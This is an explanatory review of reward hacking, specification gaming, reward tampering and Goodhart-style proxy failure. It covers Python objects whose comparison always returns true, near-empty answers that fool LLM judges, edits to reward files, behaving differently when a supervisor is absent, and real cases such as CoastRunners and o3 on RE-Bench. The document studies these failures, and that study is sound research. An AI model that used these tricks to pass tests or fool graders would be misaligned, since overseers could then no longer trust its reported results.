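A model can also pass tests by returning an object that counts as equal to everything. In Python, a test that compares the model's answer with the correct one may run comparison code that belongs to the answer. If the model has written that code to always return "true", every such test passes. This is specification gaming if the scoring process is just the test file, which the model left alone, but tampering if the scoring process includes the comparison. Everitt and colleagues accept that their definition depends on which part of the environment people interpret as the reward function, so we can't tell from the code alone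 which it is.

Flattery is ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose a chatbot learns to agree with people because a reward model, trained on human ratings, scores agreement highly. If the reward model stays fixed, this is specification gaming. But if the flattery gradually changes the raters' standards, and developers use their new ratings to update the reward model, the chatbot is influencing the process that scores it. Almost any persuasive answer could change a rater's standards, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear line between the two cases. For example, a traffic system can satisfy its users by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and both earn a high reward.

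The poster in front of the camera looks like tampering, but the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that a human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Everitt and colleagues try to handle such cases by asking whether the agent has changed the relationship between the facts that matter and what the camera shows, beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the robot's head also changes that relationship, and is usually fine, so somebody has to decide what the range is. Designers who never thought about posters probably haven't done so. Everitt and colleagues call this sort of tampering a variety of gaming.

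The clearest case of reward tampering is a model that edits the file that calculates its reward. If the edit fixes the reward at its maximum whatever the model does next, it is also wireheading. Anthropic has studied whether milder specification gaming can develop into reward tampering. A file that looks like the scoring file may have no effect on training. For example, a model that rewrites the tests in a customer's project has cheated on the task but has not touched any reward. Researchers also cannot infer the model's motive from the edit alone, since the model might be seeking reward or might have thought the task required a high score. To find out, they would have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether it still edits the file.

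## Why a maximiser would choose the cheapest scoring pattern and copy it

The stories about smiling faces depend on an argument that their authors seldom write out in full. It is about a maximiser, and it has five premises:

1. The agent's score adds up over instances, so two smiles earn twice as much as one.
2. The recogniser accepts some cheap pattern that the designers never considered.
3. The agent can find this pattern and build it.
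4. Nothing else in the agent's goal rules the pattern out.
5. The agent commands large resources.

The agent will therefore spend almost everything it has on copies of the pattern. If people have no use for the pattern, those resources are wasted, and if they include what people need to live, the outcome is much worse.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the agent has a budget B, and each copy of a pattern costs c and scores s. The agent can afford B/c copies, which earn a total of

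(B/c) × s = B × (s/c).

The agent has the same budget whichever pattern it picks, so the best pattern is the one with the highest s/c, the score per unit of budget used. Using any of the budget on a second pattern would lower the total score, because each unit used there would add less.

Here are some invented numbers for an agent that scores smiles and has a budget of 1,000,000:

| Pattern | Cost of each | Score of each | Score per unit of cost | Copies | Total score |
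|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person | 100,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10 |
| Doll | 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Printed smile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 20,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

This recogniser ranks the three patterns in the right order and gives a person twice the score of a printed smile. But a person costs two million times as much, so the agent would prefer people only if the recogniser scored them more than two million times as high. If the designers retrain the recogniser to give printed smiles a score of zero, the agent makes 50,000 dolls instead.

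### Scores that do not simply add up

Diminishing returns on the total count do not change the agent's choice. They may seem to undermine the first premise, since most people would say that the billionth smile matters less than the first, but any utility that keeps rising with the count is highest where the count is highest. Suppose every pattern scores equally and the agent's utility is the square root of the number of smiles. Twenty million printed smiles are then worth about 4,472, 50,000 dolls about 224, and ten people about 3. The gaps are narrower than in the raw counts, but the agent still chooses the printed smiles.

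Diminishing returns do make the agent more cautious. It would now choose a certain 8 million smiles over an even chance of 20 million or none, whereas an agent that simply counted smiles would gamble. So it might choose a pattern that uses more resources if it doubted that the one using the fewest would work.

If each kind of smile has its own diminishing returns, the agent produces a mixture. If it adds the square roots of the numbers of people, dolls and printed smiles, its best plan is 125 dolls, 19,950,000 printed smiles and no people. One person would add 1 to the total, but the same money spent on printing adds about 230. If it adds logarithms instead, which flatten out faster, the best plan is three people, 17,500 dolls and 7 million printed smiles. Even this result depends on somebody having listed people as a separate kind. If the list also contains a thousand varieties of printed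 smile, the agent again spends most of the budget on printing.

A cap that counts only the first ten smiles does not limit the agent's spending unless the goal also penalises using resources. Ten printed smiles use half a unit of its budget, and an agent that was certain of having made them would have no use for the rest. But it may never be quite certain. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more by becoming surer that there really are ten than by stopping, because, Bostrom argues, it might always give some probability to having hallucinated them. If reaching the cap is worth 1 and a further check would raise the agent's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, the check is worth 0.0009 and stopping is worth nothing.

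An agent might score a proportion rather than a sum, such as the share of faces that are smiling. Adding more faces does not in itself raise this score, but adding copies of an easy-to-make smiling face does. Among 100 frowning people, 9,900 printed smiles raise the share from zero to 99%, and removing the people would raise it to 100%.

### Counterfeits that recognisers accept

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave an early demonstration of the second premise in image classifiers. It used a program that altered images at random and kept the ones that a network classified most confidently. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the program produced images that looked nothing like digits, which a digit-reading network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes,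 was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds with static, but reached 88% after 5,000 rounds with regular patterns.

Many of the patterns contained some feature of the real object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network which learns only to tell classes apart needs the features that distinguish a baseball from everything else in its training set, and can ignore its other features. The network may then assign a class to a far wider range of images than its training examples cover, and Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument depends on this gap. When the researchers removed extra copies of a repeated element from an image, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so copying an element may raise the score even when a recogniser gives the whole image a single score.

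Those networks are old and small by current standards. For a language model, the recogniser is often a reward model, and *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a sound answer and one with one of 13 kinds of flaw. In one pair, a tenant asks about withholding rent, and the flawed answer supports its advice with invented or irrelevant legal authority. On the pairs held back for testing, the reward models scored the sound answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One model did so on only 21% of the pairs in which the flawed answer dropped words like "generally" and stated legal conclusions as certain. Larger models were not reliably better, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

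These flawed answers are counterfeits, but they are not especially easy to produce. The legal ones are about as long as the sound answers and took some skill to write. The second premise needs an example more like the printed smile. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one by accident while training a language model, using a second model to judge whether its answers matched a reference solution. The first model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with no reasoning, and the judge kept accepting them. When the researchers tried near-empty answers on other judges, some accepted them more than half the time. Two strong commercial models did much better, accepting at most about 4% on one set of general questions.

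Designers can train judges to reject counterfeits they know about. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, marked as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples, and the retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty answers used to test them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for counterfeits by training a model to produce poor answers that a large reward model scores highly. They then used those answers to make reward models more robust.

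Whether this defeats the premise depends on how many counterfeits are left. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their photograph network on images that had fooled it, its median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help their digit network, which the program fooled at 99.99% confidence every time. So retraining sometimes works well, but a maximiser needs only one counterfeit, and passing a test on known ones is weak evidence that no others exist.

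Designers may also struggle to guess which pattern will score highest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the models have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens. The top answers differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. One small model's highest-scoring answers included "LOVE" and "felicity", which are reasonable, so the study is little evidence of counterfeits. But it suggests that checking what one recogniser scores highest reveals little about what another will.

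### Finding the pattern and building it

Unlike a planner, an agent that learns by trial and error has to find the pattern by chance, so it may settle on a different one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a small language model that earned reward when a judge accepted its answers to maths problems. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 known kinds of worthless answer, such as a bare assertion that the answer is correct, and how often the judge accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates the *exposure*, because it predicts how often the model will earn reward for that kind of answer at the start of training.

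The model came to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first loophole it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. In two further runs, a kind of answer that the judge accepted 61% of the time beat one accepted 90% of the time, because the model produced the less accepted kind at least 3.6 times as often. Both kinds took almost no effort to write, so a maximiser would have chosen the one accepted 90% of the time.

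Training sometimes ended with the pattern a maximiser would choose. In three of the four runs where the judge preferred the losing pattern, that pattern had taken over by the end of training. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing it, so training could not strengthen it.

The researchers had helped the model exploit these loopholes by deliberately teaching it to produce some worthless answers before the main training. Without that teaching, only 19 of 174,760 responses were of any of the 14 kinds, and three training runs led to no exploitation. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers were seldom rewarded and rewarding a fake one therefore had more effect. But this was one small model in short training runs, and Zhao and colleagues do not report having taught their model the exploit it used.

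The agent may have to invest before it can build the pattern. Suppose it must spend 900,000 developing a printing press before it can print a single smile. With a budget of 500,000, it makes dolls. With 1,000,000, it develops the press and spends the rest printing two million smiles, which earn 1,000,000 points, whereas dolls would earn 40,000. The switch comes at a budget of about 904,000, and below that an observer would see no sign that the agent was interested in paper. Yudkowsky's machine, which pleases its makers until it can build molecular machinery, follows the same logic.

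### Other goals and large resources

Giving the agent several goals does not do much to defeat the fourth premise if the scores simply add. Suppose the agent also earns 5 points for each clean room, and cleaning one uses 10 units of its budget. Cleaning earns 0.5 points per unit and printing earns 10, so the agent still uses its whole budget for printing. One commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence that wants to tile the universe with sixteen things will wipe out humanity just as surely as one that wants to tile it with one.

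A prohibition is more promising, because it rules out a forbidden plan however well the plan scores. An agent that may never harm a living person cannot turn the world's farmland into paper mills. But the agent needs a way to tell what counts as harm and as a living person. If it uses a learned recogniser for that, the second premise applies again, and the agent may look for harms that the recogniser misses.

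The fifth premise mostly affects how many copies the agent makes, since B does not appear in s/c. With a budget of 10, the agent prints 200 smiles and is at worst a nuisance. But each extra unit of budget earns it another 10 points, so it gains by acquiring resources whenever acquiring a unit uses up less than a unit. A maximiser with a small budget therefore has a reason to increase it, though it may not be able to.

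### Why the pattern might be small

If each instance counts once, a smaller one usually takes fewer resources to make. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2024 online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He thinks a very wide variety of goals are best served by a great many things, each as small as it can be while still counting. People similarly buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars, because they want money left for other pleasures.

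Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence would be to value mainly tiny squiggles. Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them. He said he had never considered the question before and that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

He thinks his wider argument would hold even if the squiggles were not small. The objects could be giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system, as long as they would be worthless even to somebody with very broad sympathies. The arithmetic supports this, because a large object could still have a high score per unit of resources if it scored enough. Showing that squiggles are unlikely would therefore do little to refute him, since a critic would have to show that whatever ranks highest on that measure is likely to be worth something.

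### Ngo's compression argument

The premises so far take the agent's goal as given. Ngo suggested why a very intelligent system might end up with a squiggle-like goal that nobody gave it. He presented this as his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking, and neither endorsed it nor claimed that Yudkowsky would.

He starts from the idea that intelligence involves finding patterns, which lets a mind store information more compactly. For example, someone who recognises a cat in a picture does not need to remember every pixel. He expects that as systems become more intelligent, they will face strong pressure to compress their representations, including those of goals.

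He also thinks the simplest goals to represent will probably be ones that an agent can evaluate piece by piece and add up. An agent could count squiggles separately in each tiny volume of space, but it could not assess justice that way. The simplest goals would also apply very widely. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of the room that handles awkward cases such as doorways. A boundary taken from physics is cleaner. If goals keep getting simpler, they should therefore come to resemble squiggle-maximising.

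Ngo argues that penalising bad behaviour during training might not prevent this, because a system with almost any far-reaching goal might behave well in training to gain people's trust. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its goal, so a pressure towards simplicity could change the goal without anyone noticing. He compares the result to the most extreme hedonistic utilitarians, who would like to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. One reader replied that the vast majority of philosophers do not want this.

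One commenter objected that compressing a goal should preserve it. If a simple AI's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten, a cleverer version may represent that goal more briefly as "pick an even number", but it will still pick the same numbers. Ngo replied that some goals do not survive a better understanding of the world. Somebody who wanted to reach the edge of the Earth, and then learned that the Earth is round, might decide to go into space instead, because the old goal no longer makes sense and going into space is a simple goal in the new picture. This reply is fair for goals built on mistakes, but less convincing for a goal like human happiness, unless happiness turns out to be an equally confused idea.

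Another commenter pointed out that smarter animals seem to have more complex goals. A dog wants more complicated things than a single-celled paramecium does, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people cannot understand. A smarter mind may represent any one goal more compactly, but it can also represent goals that a simpler mind could not have. Ngo's argument holds only if the first effect is stronger than the second. These examples suggest the opposite, although they cover only a narrow range of minds.

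Ngo raised further doubts in a second post. Compressed knowledge can be slow to use, so an intelligent mind will often keep the details as well. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution does not forget the facts about animals that it explains. Ngo therefore replaced compression with a weaker claim, that more intelligent minds organise what they know around a few simple principles. He also thought that an AI would resist changes to its goals, as the paperclip maximiser does, even if this made it somewhat less intelligent. He found this intuition compelling enough to explore further, but such resistance would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, so an AI whose goal was already giant clocks would keep that goal.

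## How much true value is lost as a proxy is optimised harder

The printed smiles are an extreme case, where an agent with a large budget makes almost nothing that people want. Milder optimisation of the same proxy could do some good, since a robot that tries slightly harder to get smiles will probably tell more jokes. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy can conflict with the true objective somewhere, but their theorems do not show how soon this happens or how much true value is lost. Other researchers have tried to work out both.

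### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into four types. A company might judge a chatbot's answers by their length because longer answers have usually been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as a proxy for quality to illustrate the extremal and causal types.

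| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects noise | The longest answer is long partly because of a wordy style |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Two pages are better than one, but fifty are not better than two |
| Causal | The designers' own intervention breaks the relationship | The company demands longer answers and gets padding, because good answers were long only when they had more to say |
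| Adversarial | An agent with different goals breaks the relationship | A supplier who wants the contract finds out about the test and pads its chatbot's answers |

Regressional effects on their own make optimisation less useful but do not reverse it. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an answer scoring x points above average has an expected quality above average of

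x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, so average true quality keeps rising with the score. If true quality starts to fall, either the noise has a different distribution or another type of effect is involved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional type as the easiest to overcome, because designers can correct for noise statistically. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, since behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

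### Valued things that the proxy leaves out

A proxy may omit something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world where several valued attributes compete for the same resources and a robot's proxy covers only some of them. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

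Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each, for a utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

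Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any such incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off, by any given amount, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if the extra utility each attribute gives per unit of resources keeps shrinking and tends to zero. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example above, the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss.

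The theorem holds for any algorithm the robot uses, but it assumes that the robot maximises the proxy. A recommender that happened to stop with every attribute at 5 would have served its users as well as possible.

One remedy is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, though this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Another is to keep changing the proxy. The designers choose the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they take, let the robot improve those a little, and then choose again. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with changes to the proxy.

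### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true value rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and scored the results with the gold model.

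They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of

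log(new probability / starting probability).

If a new policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n selection, the researchers used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

They fitted a curve to each method's gold score as a function of d, the square root of the divergence. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The sample values below are invented.

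| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Score at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Sample coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| Peak for the sample | Score of 1 at d = 2 | Score of 1.48 at d = 7.4 |
| Back to the starting score | d = 4 | d = 20.1 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n selection works best with about 147 answers and loses all its benefit at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning works best at a divergence of about 55 and loses all its benefit at about 403.

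Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score fell more gently with larger proxy reward models. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Because the gold scores come from a model rather than from people, these curves leave out any loss from raters misjudging what they want.

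With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, training maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the start, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used up far more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

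Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of preference comparisons. This implies that designers should let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by about 41%. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve fitted the peak scores well, though for the smallest reward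 model a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about as well.

### Why true return rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with geometry. On the map of policies described earlier, the proxy return rises fastest to the north and the true return rises fastest to the north-east. The map has straight walls because there are limits to how often a policy can take each action. For example, the frequency of an action can't be below zero.

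Training starts somewhere in the middle and heads north, the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest. This also raises the true return, because the direction in which that rises fastest is less than 90 degrees from north. When training reaches a wall, it follows the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy return. The true return keeps rising if the wall runs north-north-east, but falls if the wall runs west-north-west, even though the proxy return still rises slowly. Each new wall turns the path further from north, so the true return becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

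The experiments used small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. The pattern is therefore common but far from inevitable, at least for proxies generated this way.

The early-stopping rule requires the designers to know the largest possible angle θ between the proxy direction and the true one. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the rate for moving due north, the proxy direction. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 71% of that rate. Moving west-north-west gains proxy return at only 38% of the due-north rate, so training stops before the true return falls.

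Sliding east-north-east also gains 38%, so training would stop there too, even though the true return would have kept rising. The designers know only that the true direction is within 45 degrees of north, so it could have been north-west. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designers underestimate the angle θ, they also lose the guarantee.

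### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty for leaving the starting policy may not protect true value if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The proxy then overrates one answer in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A new policy could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the expected proxy reward by about 10 or more, at a divergence of only 0.15. A policy that gave answers overrated by more than a million points once in every 100,000 times would also raise it by about 10 or more, at a divergence of 0.0003.

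A policy can gain any amount of extra proxy reward for almost no penalty by using ever rarer and larger errors. It behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, so its true value is hardly any better. If the chance of an error larger than t were e^(−t) instead, both of these policies would have a divergence of about 10, and using rarer, larger errors would not reduce it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. "Catastrophic" Goodhart is an example of the weak law, because true value ends up where it started.

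Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely move far from the starting policy. The scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by about 0.03.

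If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value indefinitely. Gao and colleagues saw true value fall, however, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those reward models depended on the quality of the answer. For instance, if a proxy makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the top-scoring answers will mostly be mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores.

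Designers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap may create a new mismatch between reward and true value. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

Proxies can also fail because they reward steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she would rather have healthier ice cream.

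Their main example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate step with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 100. From the common state, each attempt to reach the intermediate step has a 1% chance of success. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the common state. An agent that does what the designers want completes the cycle in 102 turns on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per turn.

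Now suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the intermediate step because it leads to the goal. Completing the cycle earns 105 proxy points in 102 turns, or 1.03 per turn, whereas staying at the intermediate step earns 5 per turn. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there forever and earn a true reward of −1 per turn, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the intermediate step is hard enough to reach from the common state. They expect trouble more generally when an agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states but can easily stay in promising states that are unrewarding in themselves.

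Standard methods of learning rewards can produce such mixtures, because people choose between clips of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next. In one idealised case, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward reflects only how promising each state is. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to fetch a key it needed. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose proxy rewards each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. The AI could keep earning reward by asking for short periods indefinitely, whereas a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

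### Which results need a maximiser

Some of these losses do not require an agent. The regressional formula applies to anybody who picks the highest of several noisy scores. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes its answers as before and a simple program chooses among them, yet the gold score still falls if n is large enough. This selection involves no planning or desire for reward. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes the related objection that, of the four types, the regressional and extremal ones have statistical definitions while the adversarial one requires an agent.

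Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any process that pushes the proxy to its limit, regardless of how the process works internally. The geometric explanation covers training that increases the proxy by roughly the steepest route, even if the resulting policy is only a set of habits. Kwa and colleagues also prove a version of their result for selecting at random among options that score above a threshold. So an agent that accepts any option with a high enough proxy score can still gain no true value, if its threshold is very high and the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed enough.

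The three-state example needs a policy that maximises long-run proxy reward, though that policy could be a habit rather than the result of a search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same researchers, makes stronger assumptions. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the best policy for a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. The paper proves that a safe proxy may need to contain a huge amount of information about what people value. In its simplest model, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe and that the agent can bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The proxy must then contain about 4 million bits of information about what people value to give an even chance of a safe result.

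This calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but they still expect the requirement to be impractically large. In their model, random behaviour is fairly safe, because an untrained robot just falls over. They also prove that when optimisation pressure is limited, a proxy containing very little information can be better than no proxy.

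The measured curves may understate how much true value is lost when more capable agents optimise a proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

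## Gaming observed in evolved programs, game-playing agents and language models

Researchers were collecting cases of specification gaming long before anyone plotted overoptimisation curves, and by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had listed about 60. Such a list can show which designs are capable of gaming, but not how common gaming is, because people tend to report the cases that surprise or amuse them. Three of the best-known cases come from very different designs.

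### An empty list, a paused game and a burning boat

GenProg repairs faulty programs by a process modelled on evolution. It makes many variants of a program, tests each one, and makes further variants of those that do best. Westley Weimer and colleagues, who developed GenProg, gave it a program that sorted lists wrongly, along with tests that checked for numbers out of order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

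In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote software that played Nintendo games. It recorded a person playing, picked out values in the console's memory that tended to rise, and chose its own button presses by simulating how they would change those values. This worked fairly well in Super Mario Bros. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and when it was about to lose, it paused the game and left it paused.

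In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained by *model-free* reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Training strengthened actions that had led to points, but did not give the agent a model for predicting their effects. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

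| Case | What earned a high score | What did the optimising | Did the finished system plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | No numbers out of order | Selection among variants | No |
| Tetris player | Rising values in the console's memory | Search through button presses during play | Yes |
| CoastRunners boat | The game's points | Training on past rewards | No |

So gaming requires a process that favours high scores and a loophole the process can reach, but not planning or a written goal. Murphy's software found its loophole by simulation, while GenProg and the boat found theirs by chance.

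### Language models on a grid

A language model agent combines features of these designs. Developers train it partly by reward, and it can also write out its options and compare them during a task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether such models would game a score they had not been trained on. They used the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small games that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017 for simpler agents, and presented each grid to the models as text. In five of the games, the *observed reward* the agent collects differs from a *hidden reward* that measures what the designers want.

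One of the five, Boat Race, resembles a small version of CoastRunners. The agent earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track in the right direction, and the hidden reward measures its progress around the track. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept stepping onto one arrow and back off again, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed laps.

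| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe both GPT-5-mini and the Instruct version of Qwen as exploiting the game, but the scores only partly support this. The model that completed laps earned the most observed reward and the most hidden reward, so a maximiser would have had no reason to loop as GPT-5-mini did. The Instruct version failed to exploit the game, since its observed reward was negative.

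The prompts also left out the goal, because the researchers did not want to reveal what counted as safe behaviour. When they told the Instruct version to complete laps, its hidden reward rose by 31 points, but it still did worse than the Thinking version did without that instruction.

In another game, Absent Supervisor, taking a short cut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers its hidden reward. GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4. But all four models in the study preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, and their prompts did not mention any penalty, so they may just have been taking the shortest route.

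Good scores can be equally misleading. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an object to collect.

The study's strongest evidence comes from four sizes of an older Qwen model, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the observed reward. The models did badly on both rewards before training. Afterwards, the two largest settled into the back-and-forth loop in Boat Race, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

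The trained models got slightly less reward from their loop than Qwen3-235B-Thinking got from its laps. The trained models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce full laps. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed use of the shortcut but did not prevent it. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that trial and error first reinforces the use of a loophole the model already tends to stumble on, whether or not it earns the most reward.

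### Coding agents that look for the answer

Programming tasks give an agent many more ways to cheat than a grid does. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a write-up of a one-week replication project, OpenAI's o3 was among the models that did this most. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason, so its reward hacking could have come from either the training or the reasoning.

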